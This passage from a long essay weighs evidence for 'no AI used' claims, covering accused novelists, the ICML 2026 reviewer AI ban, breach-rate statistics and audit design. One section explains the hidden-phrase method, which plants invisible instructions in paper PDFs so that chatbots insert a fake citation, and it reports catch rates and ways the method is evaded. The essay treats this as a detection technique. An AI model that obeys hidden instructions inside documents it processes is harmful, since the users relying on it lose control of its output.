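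Falade denies that AI wrote any of the book. According to SmarterArticles, he responded with time-stamped drafts, written notes and dated WhatsApp messages about its development. He acknowledged using AI for research, including the chemistry of disposing of a body. The model ran on his own computer, so no AI company would have usage logs that could settle the matter. He also says nobody ever asked him about AI, which contradicts his agents' account.

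Plagiarism Today takes the withdrawal as a sign of serious doubts, since the agents probably gave up at least $300,000 in commission. That is fair evidence that their doubts were sincere but weaker evidence that they were right, because an agent who sells publishers a book with doubtful copyright could lose more than one commission.

It is unclear what evidence would have satisfied them. Taken literally, an account of how a manuscript "fully evolved" would have to start with the first idea, which hardly any novelist could document. A more ordinary standard would be whether Falade more likely than not wrote the book himself. His drafts and messages might meet that standard, but public reports don't show whether anyone with a say in the deal examined them. His evidence may have been judged insufficient or never considered.

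Kathryn O'Connor Mertens's agent, Sara O'Keefe, also decided quickly, dropping her despite 11 drafts of her novel, *Wild Horse Country*. O'Keefe had earlier run portions of the book through two other detectors, and both had rated it human. She heard about Pangram's result at nine in the morning. By the time she wrote to colleagues that day, in a letter Kathleen Schmidt reposted on Substack, she had dropped the author and suspended all deals.

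If the book has 80,000 words, reading 11 drafts would take nearly 60 hours, so O'Keefe can't have read them all closely between the call and the letter. Mertens admits using Grammarly for punctuation, grammar and formatting but denies that AI wrote her prose.

### What The Yetee showed its customers

The Yetee, which sells clothing and other merchandise based on video games, had much less trouble defending itself. When people suspected that two of its products contained AI art, its president published an open letter repeating that the company bans generative AI from its product designs. The letter included some of the original sketches and a statement from the artist, who works under the name Thanuki.

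Critics pointed out that the illustrations differed from the games' own designs, much as viewers of the *James Pond* trailer noticed the cow's missing milk container. The Yetee replied that its artists interpret the games they draw, and that the developers review and approve every design. Critics also found Thanuki's use of several styles suspicious. She answered that she enjoys experimenting and offered to share her files and layers.

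The sketches make her account more believable, but an image generator can turn a finished illustration into a rough pencil sketch in seconds. The company also chose which sketches to publish, and it had products to sell. Layered files would be stronger evidence if someone independent examined them. The game developers presumably have their own copies of early versions, which would be stronger still because neither Thanuki nor The Yetee could change the dates on them. The letter includes no confirmation from the developers.

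The Yetee only had to offer an explanation that well-disposed customers could accept, which it did. Falade faced a standard that perhaps nobody could meet, though the sketches aren't obviously better evidence than his drafts and messages. The Yetee could also keep selling its products itself, while Falade depended on his agents.

### Is it fair to ask?

Demanding records puts the burden of proof on people who may have done nothing wrong. Some writers worry that being wrongly flagged for AI use could ruin their reputations before they can respond, as Johnston reports in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026). In *Novels, AI and “Evidence”* (Trainer, 2026), an intellectual property lawyer who also writes novels asks whether authors must now keep their daily edits, completed drafts and editors' notes.

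The usual reply is that keeping records takes almost no effort or money if you start early. Plagiarism Today advises authors to write in software that keeps a history, save all their notes, disclose every use of AI and back everything up. Storage is no obstacle. The plain text of an 80,000-word novel takes up about half a megabyte, so a copy for each of 300 working days would fit on a cheap memory stick.

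Keeping records of the writing process works well for someone starting a novel on a laptop today. It doesn't help an author who finished a book last year and kept only the final version, and it helps less with people who write by hand, dictate, or share a computer. Honest authors also differ in how carefully they keep records, and a dishonest author who expects to be questioned may keep better records than any of them.

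Records of the making process can also expose an author's private life, and cheap storage doesn't solve that problem. An edit history preserves what she deleted, such as a cruel paragraph about a sister. A screen recording may capture her bank balance and a source's name. She can refuse to hand these records over, but once someone has accused her of using AI, refusing makes her look guilty.

The burden may also fall unevenly. Falade told the *Guardian* that three Black authors had received major deals that year and that all three deals had been cancelled or disrupted over suspicions about AI, while popular white writers who discuss using AI are "still doing fine". Katsha (2026), in *$2M Book Deal for Black Author Falls Apart Over AI Use Allegations*, notes that he didn't name the others. Three cases are too few to measure bias, but bias can easily influence agents and publishers when they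 decide case by case whose drafts to question. Asking every author for the same records would reduce that risk.

### Before or after the accusation

Thélyson Orélien's case shows how weak a record can be when an author assembles it late. In September 2026 his Montreal publisher, Boréal, disclosed that it was helping him document his work on *C'était ça ou mourir*. *Quebec author abandons effort to document novel’s origins amid AI allegations* (Glorieux, 2026) reports that he had given up by mid-October. Boréal accepted his decision but said it would have preferred to provide "definitive answers". It cut ties with him later that month, citing metadata.

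An author who compiles a record after an accusation knows which passages look suspicious and can choose what to include and when to stop. If she gives drafts to someone else as she writes, she loses that control, so the record is stronger evidence. Falade's WhatsApp messages may be his best evidence for the same reason, since the recipients should have their own copies.

An author can record when a draft existed without showing it to anyone at the time. Every week, she computes a hash of her manuscript and sends only the hash to a time-stamping service, so the service can't read the text. If someone accuses her of using generative AI two years later, she can release the drafts, and anyone can confirm that each one matches its hash and existed by the date on the stamp.

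The stamp doesn't show who wrote the draft, so a cheat could submit AI text every Friday. But he would have to plan the deception from the first week, and he couldn't change a stamped draft once a later detector could identify it as AI text.

Drafts deposited during writing could be stronger evidence of honesty than drafts produced on request, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose half of accused authors are honest, and that 80% of honest authors and 60% of cheats could produce plausible drafts when asked. Producing them would raise the probability that an author is honest from 50% to only 57%. If 80% of honest authors but only 20% of cheats deposited drafts as they wrote, having done so would raise it to 80%.

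Better records also do more harm to honest authors who have none. In that second case, an accused author with no lodged drafts would have only a 20% chance of being honest, even though one in five honest authors would have lodged none. The harm is much smaller when few authors lodge drafts. If 10% of honest authors and 1% of cheats lodged them, having drafts would raise the chance of honesty to 91%, and having none would lower it only to 48%.

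## How often are promises not to use AI broken?

None of the groups that issue the labels described so far appears to have published the share of works whose makers promised not to use AI but used it anyway. The Authors Guild, the Society of Authors and Humanable count the works they have certified, but those counts don't show how many of the certificates are accurate.

Counting scandals doesn't measure how often these promises are broken, because nobody knows how many broken promises stay hidden for each one that comes out. Suppose the press exposes 10 false certificates among 5,000 books. The breach rate is 0.2% if the press catches every breach, and 20% if it catches one in a hundred. To measure the rate, somebody has to list everyone who made the promise, then check all of them or a random sample. The best attempt so far comes from an academic conference, where thousands of experts agreed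 to review papers without AI.

### The ban at ICML

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is one of the largest meetings in AI research. In 2026, about 17,900 reviewers assessed 24,661 papers to help the organisers decide which to accept. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the two rules they worked under. The conservative rule banned AI at every stage, apart from inadvertent use in tools like web search and grammar checkers. The permissive rule let reviewers use AI to understand a paper and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

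ICML reviewers stated in advance which rule they would accept. About 16% preferred the ban, 34% preferred the permissive rule and 50% would take either. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, the organisers' account by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, stresses that nobody who strongly preferred the permissive rule ended up under the ban. ICML put about 63% of reviewers, or roughly 11,000 people, under the ban. At most about a quarter of them had asked for it, and most of the others had only agreed to accept it.

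The organisers had tried to predict compliance. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of past reviewers that drew 74 replies. It asked, among other things, whether those who preferred the permissive rule would obey a ban. The organisers concluded that disobedience would be "non-negligible, but not rampant", though they warned that people may answer hypothetical questions in ways that make themselves look good.

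Three checks on the real reviews gave very different results:

| Check | What it covered | Share in apparent breach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden phrases | About 53,000 reviews under the ban | 1.5% | Catches little except pasted chatbot output |
| Anonymous survey | 732 reviewers who said they were under the ban | 22.5% | Voluntary, and left out people already caught |
| AI detector | A sample of reviews of papers under the ban | 48% | Unknown error rate on new reviews |

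### How the hidden phrases worked

A reviewer who wants a chatbot to write a review will usually upload the paper as a PDF. In *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) used this to detect such reviews. The review organisers add an instruction to the PDF that software reads but people don't see, for example in white letters on a white page. The instruction might be to start the review with a made-up citation, such as "Following Baker et al. (2008)". The organisers then search the finished reviews for the planted text. The researchers also tried a subtler method, a font that displays one sentence on the page while the file contains another.

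The method depends on randomly choosing the citation hidden in each paper's file. An honest reviewer can't know which one was chosen, so with 109,989 possible citations, the chance of matching it by accident is about one in 110,000, regardless of how the reviewer writes. AI detectors judge style, so they can't guarantee this.

ICML hid two phrases in each paper, drawn from a dictionary of 170,000. If an honest review happens to contain ten phrases from the dictionary, the chance that a particular hidden phrase is among them is one in 17,000, so testing for one phrase would wrongly flag about three of the 53,000 reviews. Requiring both phrases lowers the chance of even one false flag across the whole conference to about one in 5,000. ICML calculated a chance of one in 10,000. A person also read every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was only mentioning it.

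The 795 flagged reviews are therefore about as close to proof as this kind of evidence gets. They make up 1.5% of the reviews under the ban, and the 506 people who submitted them make up about 4.5% of the reviewers.

The method misses far more than it catches, but few of its misses happen because chatbots ignore the instruction. In Rao and colleagues' tests on models from around 2024, the fake citation appeared in 98.6% of AI-written reviews, and more than 94% of marked reviews kept their mark after another model paraphrased them. Shortly before the 2026 deadline, the organisers found success rates above 80% for most models. If a fifth of the pasted reviews escaped detection because the chatbot ignored the instruction, the true share would be 1.9% instead of 1.5%.

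A much bigger gap is that reviewers can use AI without leaving a planted phrase in their reviews. They might ask a chatbot to explain one method, have it tidy a finished draft without uploading the paper, or rewrite its output by hand. The trick was also publicly known for nearly the whole review period, and Agarwal and colleagues admit that it may catch only "the most egregious and careless uses".

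The same test flagged 2.9% of the roughly 34,000 reviews under the permissive rule, where ICML took no action. The difference between the two groups doesn't show that the ban halved careless use, because reviewers had largely chosen their own group, and those who asked for permission to use AI were presumably keener on it to begin with.

### What reviewers admitted

In July 2026, about two months after the review period, Kim and colleagues invited reviewers to take an anonymous survey. Of the 732 who said they had worked under the ban, 165 (22.5%) reported using AI.

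The survey left out the 506 reviewers caught by the hidden phrases, but the effect is modest. Including them raises the rate to about 26%, assuming the other reviewers under the ban behaved like the respondents.

The low response rate matters more, since only about one in 15 of the reviewers under the ban answered. Those who had kept the rule may have been more willing to respond, and some who had broken it may have denied this even anonymously. Another 124 respondents said they were unsure which rule had applied to them, and Kim and colleagues suspect that some of them didn't want to say. ICML's top-rated reviewers were also over-represented, but correcting for this changed the result only slightly, to 23.3%.

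Respondents who admitted inappropriate or borderline use often blamed their workload, time pressure or doubt about what was allowed. Among reviewers who had not used AI and explained why, 62% mentioned obeying the ban.

A larger share of respondents reported breaking the permissive rule. Of the 425 who worked under it, 36.5% reported at least one expressly prohibited use, such as having AI suggest feedback or draft part of the review. Almost everyone in this group used AI for something, and about 40% of those users broke the rule. The two groups had different preferences from the start, so the comparison doesn't prove that partial bans work less well. It is still discouraging for labels, since most of the workable ones allow some AI use and rely on makers to stay within the limits.

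Some reviewers wanted a complete ban because they thought any permitted use would gradually expand. Others argued that unenforceable rules "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors".

### What the detector found, and what the ban achieved

Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of 800 reviews through the detector Pangram and weighted the results to represent the whole conference. Pangram classed 52% of the reviews of papers under the ban as human-written, plus or minus about six points, and the rest as AI-generated or mixed.

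False alarms probably don't explain a figure that high, since Pangram hardly ever flagged human writing in tests on older texts, though nobody can verify this for reviews from 2026. Light polishing doesn't explain it either. In Saha and colleagues' experiment, Pangram flagged about a quarter of the reviews that AI had only polished, so at that rate it would have flagged about 25% of the reviews here even if all of them had been polished. Heavier rewriting may account for some of the difference, since Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flags it much more often.

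The gap between the detector's and the survey's results is harder to explain because the detector counted reviews while the survey counted people. If 22.5% of reviewers had used AI in every review they wrote, only about 22.5% of reviews would contain any. Either many rule-breakers denied using AI or didn't answer the survey, or Pangram makes more mistakes on recent reviews than on old ones. This evidence can only narrow the breach rate to roughly between a quarter and a half.

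Several of the people who wrote and enforced the ban also wrote the study, and one of them helped invent the hidden-phrase method. They had an interest in showing that it worked, but they published results that make their enforcement look weak, which is a reason to take the results seriously.

To measure the ban's effect, ICML randomly assigned 1,008 reviewers to the ban and 912 to the permissive rule. All of them were willing to accept either rule, and their papers all allowed AI. Kim and colleagues then used Pangram to test 500 reviews from each group, all of papers that both groups had reviewed. Pangram classed 48.2% of the reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% under the permissive rule.

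The rules were assigned at random, so the ban very likely caused the difference. It reduced the share of reviews with signs of AI by a fifth, from about 65% to 52%. Promises not to use AI therefore do change behaviour, though this ban left most of the AI use in place.

Reviewers who had asked for the ban also seem to have followed it more often. Pangram classed 59% of their reviews as human-written, compared with 47% for reviewers who would have accepted either rule. Still, about four in ten reviews by people who had asked for the ban showed signs of AI use.

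Authors would have had little chance of noticing these broken promises, which makes a human review a credence good in much the same way as a human novel. Among papers whose authors allowed AI in reviewing, ICML moved a random tenth to the policy that banned it. It accepted 27.0% of these papers and 26.5% of the others, and their average scores were almost identical.

### What happened to those who were caught

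ICML required each submission to nominate one of its authors as a reviewer. If that person broke the ban, ICML rejected the paper. It rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because of 398 reviewers. The other 108 reviewers who broke the ban had no paper at stake. ICML deleted every flagged review. It also removed 51 reviewers, along with all their reviews, because more than half of their reviews had been flagged.

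These penalties are harsh compared with the benefit of saving a few hours. They also punish co-authors, who may not have known what their colleague was doing. Some offenders wrote to the organisers to accept responsibility.

If 26% of reviewers broke the ban, ICML caught about one in six of them, and if half did, it caught about one in eleven. Either chance of being caught should deter a calculating person from risking months of work on a paper. But the risk depended on how the reviewer used AI. It was very high for someone who uploaded the PDF and pasted in the answer, and almost zero for someone who polished a draft in a separate window. A heavy penalty does little to discourage the kinds of AI use that the check can't detect.

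### Broken promises and missing disclosures

Ten cancer journals banned generative AI in peer review in late 2023. For *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran 29,544 reviewers' comments through an AI detector. Flagged comments fell from 46 to 34 in the quarter when the ban began, a drop of 26%, although the study's summary gives it as more than 50%. The numbers then started rising again, and in 2024 the detector flagged 348 of 7,211 comments, or 4.8%.

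Nearly all of those flags are probably correct, because the detector flagged only 4 of 12,908 comments written before ChatGPT was released. The rate is much lower than at ICML, perhaps because the reviews are two years older and cancer researchers use chatbots less than AI researchers do. A reviewer who never read the journals' policy may have broken a rule without breaking a promise.

Most other research on hidden AI use measures how often people fail to disclose it. An author who uses ChatGPT to correct her English and doesn't mention it may be breaking a journal's rule, but she hasn't told anyone that she worked without AI. Counting cases like hers as broken promises would make promises look less reliable than they are.

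In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) examined the full text of 75,172 scientific papers published since 2023 and found that 76 of them, about 0.1%, disclosed help from AI with the writing. They estimate that in early 2025 there was one disclosure for every 40 papers with statistical signs of AI. But only 27 of the 5,114 journals whose policies they collected banned AI. Another 3,556 allowed it if authors disclosed it, and nearly all the rest had no policy that He and Bu could identify.

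The 0.1% disclosure rate probably exaggerates how much AI use went undisclosed. He and Bu searched the methods and acknowledgements sections, but some journals collect disclosures in a cover letter or an online form. They also didn't know when each journal had introduced its policy, so some of the papers may predate the rules. Their more useful finding here is that AI use grew just as fast in journals with a policy as in journals without one.

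Authors disclose AI use much more often when asked directly. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found AI statements in 64% of the 19,525 submissions it examined from ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference. ICLR encouraged authors to add a separate section on AI use and announced that it would reject papers that used AI extensively without disclosing it. At EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference where authors could disclose AI use in a checklist, 40% of accepted papers had a statement.

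Almost half of the ICLR statements also listed tasks for which the authors had *not* used AI, which makes them no-AI promises about part of the paper. One such statement, that AI had played no part in the ideas, the methods or the design of the experiments, appeared word for word in 95 submissions. Mohapatra and Pruthi checked whether the papers shared authors, which would have explained the repetition, and found that they did not. Pangram rated the statement itself as AI-generated. All 95 promises may still be true, but a promise that authors can copy from elsewhere gives readers very little reason to believe it.

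Since 2023, the JAMA Network's medical journals have required authors and reviewers to answer questions about AI use, according to Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*. An author who used AI and answers "no" makes a false statement, which is closer to a broken promise than staying silent would be.

Evidence from newspapers mostly doesn't show how often these promises are broken. Russell and colleagues ran 186,507 articles from the summer of 2025 through Pangram, an AI detector, which flagged 9.1% as partly or wholly AI-generated. They then read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed any AI use. But 186 of the 200 newspapers had no public policy on AI, and just two banned it. So even if every flag was correct, at most two of these articles broke a public promise not to use AI.

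Russell and colleagues also point to an article that Pangram rated as human-written but that contained an apparently AI-generated quotation, which the person quoted had probably supplied to the reporter. A newspaper that promised to print nothing from AI would have to check the press releases it uses as well as what its staff write.

Employees say they often break AI rules. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries. The workplace results come from the more than 32,000 who had jobs, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. Almost half of these employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 57% had hidden their AI use or presented AI output as their own work. The survey was anonymous, but Gillespie and colleagues think people may still have under-reported.

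These figures don't measure how often no-AI promises are broken either, because many of the broken policies will have been about something else, such as uploading customer data to a public chatbot. They are still relevant to what a manager can promise, because more than half of the employees had used AI at work without knowing whether they were allowed to. A studio head who assumes that staff who say nothing are complying is therefore taking a considerable risk.

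### Are reviewers like firms?

ICML's reviewers resemble the makers of labelled products in some important ways. They accepted a clear rule, worked where nobody could watch them, and had a good deal to lose, and AI would have saved them time.

But reviewing is a chore done under a deadline, while most novelists presumably want to write their novels. The reviewers were also AI researchers, who know the tools unusually well. They earned no extra money by accepting the ban, whereas a label may increase a firm's sales, so the firm has more to gain from a false promise and more to lose if it gets caught. And authors apply for a label, so they most resemble the reviewers who had asked for the ban, not the larger group who went along with it.

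A reviewer also promises only for herself, and the risk that someone breaks a promise grows with the number of people it covers, as it did for the film with 200 suppliers. If ten people at a studio each had a 22.5% chance of breaking the rule, independently of the others, the chance that all ten kept it would be about 8%. Colleagues influence one another, so that chance could be much higher at a studio with a strong culture, or lower at one with impossible deadlines.

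ICML's breach rate therefore doesn't predict the rate for books or games. Friedman's guess of 25 to 50% for some small presses covers almost the same range, but that could be a coincidence. The gap between the rates that different checks found at ICML would probably appear in those industries too. A label issuer that counted only proven cases at ICML would have reported a breach rate of 1.5%.

### How a label could measure its own breach rate

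Unlike journalists, a certifier has a complete register of everyone who promised not to use AI. It could test a random sample of their titles and publish the results. Random selection matters because complaints mostly concern famous books and obvious cheating.

The certifier would then have to correct the share of flagged books for the detector's errors. If *q* is that share, and *d* and *f* are again the detection rate and the false-positive rate, the breach rate *b* is

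b = (q − f) / (d − f).

Suppose the certifier tests 500 random books and the detector flags 23, or 4.6%. If the detector has a false-positive rate of 0.1% and catches 90% of breaches, the breach rate is about 5%. If it catches only half of breaches, the breach rate is about 9%, and if it catches only a quarter because most cheats just have AI polish their prose, the breach rate is about 18%. The certifier can narrow this range by paying a few authors to break the rule on purpose, in the ways it expects other authors to, and counting how many of their texts the detector catches.

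Some AI use leaves no trace in the finished book, so the certifier also needs to ask people. An ordinary anonymous survey is a start if it goes to everyone on the register, including authors whose certificates the certifier has withdrawn. But authors may doubt that a survey is anonymous when it comes from the body that can withdraw their certificates.

Randomised response, a survey technique introduced by the statistician Stanley Warner in 1965, protects an author who admits to using AI even if the survey isn't anonymous. In one version, each author tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, she answers "yes". If it lands tails, she says truthfully whether she broke the rule against using AI. Suppose 1,000 authors take part and 560 answer "yes". About 500 of them will have tossed heads, so the other 60 are admissions from the roughly 500 authors who tossed tails, which gives a breach rate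 of about 12%. No single "yes" proves that an author broke the rule, because she may have tossed heads.

The protection makes the estimate less precise, so the certifier needs many more replies than it would in an ordinary survey. Some authors will also refuse to answer "yes" after tossing heads, because it feels like confessing to something they didn't do, and that lowers the estimate.

A certifier can't use hidden phrases because it doesn't give authors a file to work from, but a publisher sends files to copy-editors and translators. The publisher could hide an instruction in a manuscript to learn whether they feed it to a chatbot. That would address the sort of breach that Mia Ballard blamed on her editor, but it could also damage relations with honest freelancers. When the NeurIPS conference planted hidden prompts in its papers in 2026, people protested on social media, according to The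 Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*. Some reviewers at ICML already considered the method obsolete, because newer models can spot the instruction and leave it out.

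## What makes an audit of a "none was used" claim trustworthy?

A certifier that measures its own breach rate has a reason to want a low one, because its income depends on people believing the label. Buyers would have more reason to trust an outside audit, in which an independent inspector examines a sample of the works for signs of AI use. But an audit may report no cheating because there was none, because the inspector couldn't detect it, or because the inspector chose not to disclose it, and buyers couldn't tell from the report which of these had happened.

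### How much does a clean audit prove?

Suppose that a share *b* of the works under a label break its rule, and that each inspection catches a breach with probability *q*. If the auditor picks works at random, the chance that *n* inspections find nothing is

(1 − bq)^n.

If 5% of a label's works are in breach, an auditor who inspects 60 works perfectly has a 5% chance of finding no breaches. If each inspection has only a 50% chance of catching a breach, the chance of finding none rises to 22%.

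Vets use the same reasoning to decide how many animals to test for a disease. *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables*, from the US Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service, gives the example of a disease that has infected 10% of a large herd and a test that detects 86% of infected animals. The vet needs to test 33 animals to reduce the chance of missing the disease to about 5%, whether the herd has 1,000 animals or 100,000. A label with 100,000 songs therefore needs no larger a sample than a label with 5,000 books to reach the same confidence.

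Surgeons have a shortcut for the reverse question of how risky an operation might be if it has never gone wrong. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the *rule of three*. If none of *n* patients has had a complication, and *n* is above 30, the risk is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This follows from the formula with q = 1, because (1 − b)^n drops to 5% when b × n is about 3. Sixty perfect inspections that find nothing would put the breach rate below about 5%, and 300 would put it below 1%.

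The shortcut works for surgeons because they rarely overlook a death on the operating table. Inspectors can easily overlook AI use, and the limit then becomes 3/(nq):

| Share of breaches that an inspection catches | Chance that 60 inspections find nothing, if 5% of works are in breach | Inspections needed to cut that chance to 5% | Upper limit on the breach rate after 60 clean inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
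| 100% | 5% | 59 | About 5% |
| 50% | 22% | 119 | About 10% |
| 25% | 47% | 239 | About 20% |
| 10% | 74% | 598 | About 50% |

The bottom row is plausible, since ICML's hidden phrases caught only somewhere between one in eleven and one in six of the reviewers who broke the ban. An auditor with a method that weak could inspect 60 books, find no violations, and still be unable to rule out that half the books carrying the label violate it.

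A larger sample doesn't help with breaches that the inspection can't detect. If the auditor can't tell that a plot came from a chatbot, a thousand clean inspections provide no evidence that the plots were written without one. An honest audit report would therefore give separate limits for generated text, generated pictures and borrowed ideas, and state where it can't give one.

The auditor also has to measure *q*, for instance by planting breaches among the works. If the inspectors catch 15 of 30, the true catch rate is probably between 32% and 68%. A cautious auditor would use the lower figure, which would raise the limit after 60 clean inspections from 10% to about 16%.

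An audit can also raise false alarms. If an inspection wrongly flags 1% of honest works, an audit of 60 honest works has a 45% chance of reporting at least one breach. APHIS's formula assumes no false alarms, so the agency recommends confirming positive results with further tests, although this also means missing more real cases. *A new web application for determining sample size in freedom-from-disease testing* (Green, 2025) offers a way to plan samples when a test can both raise false alarms and miss real cases.

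The guide to epiR, an epidemiology software package, notes that vets could prove a disease is absent only by testing every animal with a perfect test. A sample can only show that the disease is probably rarer than some stated level. Similarly, an auditor can report that fewer than 5% of a label's books probably break the rule, but can't promise a reader that her book follows it.

### What happened when firms stopped choosing their auditors

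Even a good inspection is of little use if the inspector has a reason to hide the result. The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the most polluting factories must have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 plants, run with the state's pollution regulator.

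Under the existing system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a thorough one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors probably reported readings they had not taken.

The researchers changed the system for a random half of the plants. They assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings agreed with the engineers' also earned more.

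Towards the end, the engineers also repeated readings at some plants under the old system. The auditors had reported about 85% of those readings as within the legal limit, but the engineers found that only 56% were, so about 29% falsely showed compliance. For particles in boiler smoke, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but the engineers found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, presumably because such numbers looked believable and attracted no attention.

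The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement wasn't just due to better auditors signing up. Pollution at the plants also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary). Most of that drop came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

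The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat readings, because every plant in the reformed group got all three. Reported pollution did jump when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the results may not carry over to other industries.

Under the old system, auditors' wish to be hired again outweighed rules that looked strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. A label for human-made work would have much the same weakness if makers chose and paid its inspectors, even if it published a strict code of conduct for them.

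But an honest audit might change makers' behaviour less than it changed the plants'. The plants had good reason to fear a bad report, because the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of them in the year before the experiment, whereas most labelling schemes can only withdraw a logo.

### What food inspectors and drug testers can look for

Organic farmers also make a negative claim, mainly that they used no synthetic pesticides or fertilisers. In the United States, a certifier visits each certified farm every year, examines its purchase and sales records, and tests crops from at least 5% of the farms for pesticide residues. A residue is a physical trace that the farmer can't edit, but standard residue tests don't detect synthetic fertiliser, so inspectors depend heavily on those records.

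Paperwork can also be falsified. Between 2010 and 2017, the Missouri farmer Randy Constant led a scheme that sold more than $142 million worth of grain, most of it falsely labelled as organic. Constant had some certified fields, and organic corn looks like any other corn. In 2019 a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison. One good defence against such fraud is to compare what a farm sells with what its certified fields could have grown, and American rules now require inspectors to make this kind of comparison.

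An auditor could also compare the hours a studio paid artists for with the hours its art would have taken to make by hand. Suppose a game has 600 portraits that would each take a painter about ten hours. That is 6,000 hours of work, or more than three painters working full-time for a year. If the studio's accounts show payments to only one painter, the auditor has reason to ask how the other portraits were made. The comparison works less well for a novelist, who doesn't pay herself by the hour, and it won't reveal AI use that saved only a few hours.

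Labels for food made without genetically modified (GM) crops can be checked more precisely, because laboratories can find the inserted DNA and estimate how much of an ingredient is modified. Regulators can therefore set a numerical threshold. In the European Union, a food needs no GM label if accidental or unavoidable traces make up no more than 0.9% of an ingredient, so a miller doesn't have to relabel flour because of a little GM dust from a neighbour's lorry.

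A no-AI rule could include a similar allowance for accidents like the stray filter at UK Games Expo, but AI use has no natural unit. A detector can estimate how many of a novel's words AI wrote, but it would miss a plot twist that a chatbot suggested and the author put into words, even though the twist may account for half of the book's appeal. The rule therefore needs a list of permitted uses as well as a percentage. Food inspectors have a similar problem with highly refined oil, which contains little or no DNA even if it came from a genetically modified crop. They have to trace the oil back to the field, much as an auditor would have to trace a plot back to its first notes.

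Drug testing in sport faces perhaps the most determined cheats. Testers look in blood or urine for banned drugs or the substances they break down into, but some drugs leave the body quickly and the tests miss others. Laboratories analysed 288,865 samples in 2023, and 0.80% had suspicious results, according to Athletics Africa's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report* (WADA is the World Anti-Doping Agency). This isn't the share of athletes who cheat, because some of those results came from athletes with medical permission and one athlete can account for several samples.

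Anonymous surveys suggest a far higher share. *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich, Pope and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 1,203 athletes at the 2011 athletics world championships about doping in the past year. The researchers used a method similar to the coin toss, in which a friend's or relative's birthday determined whether an athlete answered the doping question or a harmless one. They estimated that 43.6% had doped. The estimate fell to about 30% when they left out the fastest responders, who may have tapped "yes" without reading. Of the 440 athletes who took a drug test at the event, two tested positive.

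The survey figure may still be too high. A review by Petróczi, who worked on the 2011 survey, Sagoe and colleagues, *Charting the Scientific Landscape of Indirect Estimation Models in Doping Prevalence Research* (2026), found that estimates from such surveys ranged from 0 to 57.1% and depended heavily on how researchers allowed for athletes who hadn't followed the instructions. A pooled analysis cited in the review puts past-year doping among competitive athletes at 14.3%. Researchers have also lowered more recent estimates, from about 20% to 16% for the Commonwealth Games and from 36% to 28% for the Spanish championships, in a new version that a journal had yet to accept, according to *One in five Commonwealth Games athletes admitted to doping* (2025).

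Even if only 14.3% of the 440 tested athletes had doped in the past year, that would be about 63 people, and the tests caught two. The comparison is a little unfair because a test can detect only what is still in the body that day. But at that rate of positive results, tests on 60 athletes would find nothing about three times out of four. If biological tests miss this much, auditors should be cautious about how much clean records prove.

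Drug testers detect more doping when they track an athlete's blood values over time, in a record called the Athlete Biological Passport. Ulrich and colleagues cite passport data that suggest doping rates of about 14%, compared with the 1–2% of samples that test positive. An author who deposits drafts while writing gives an auditor a similar record, though drafts are much easier to fake than blood values.

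AI use leaves evidence, but mostly outside the finished work. There may be a chat history, a subscription bill, a generated picture in an old project folder, or a contractor who remembers what happened. A no-AI auditor has to ask the maker for most of this evidence, whereas a drug tester can take a sample. If the maker ran the model at home, as Jerry Falade said he did, there may be no third-party record.

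### How far present certifiers fall short

A trustworthy no-AI audit would start with a clear rule about which uses of AI are breaches. Someone other than the maker would pick the works to inspect at random from the full register, after publication and without warning. Makers would have agreed in advance to show the inspector their drafts, accounts and contractors' statements, because an inspector who sees only what the maker selects will rarely find breaches.

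The label's owner would assign the inspectors and pay them a flat fee from a pool that all makers pay into. The fee must cover the cost of a proper inspection. In Gujarat, some auditors charged less than the work cost, a sign that they weren't doing it. At $30 an hour, Humanable's fee of $1 per song would pay for two minutes of an inspector's time, which isn't enough to listen to most songs in full.

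Another body would then repeat some of the inspections. Repeating them would be less effective than it was in Gujarat, where engineers could measure the smoke again. A second inspector who reads the same drafts may notice that the first was careless or lenient, but a good forgery could fool them both. Planted breaches are a better test, since the people who planted them know what the inspectors should find.

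| Certifier | Who pays | Why it might be lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Humanable | The artist | It earns money on each song it certifies |
| Books By People | The publisher, as a member | A publisher that fails the review may leave |
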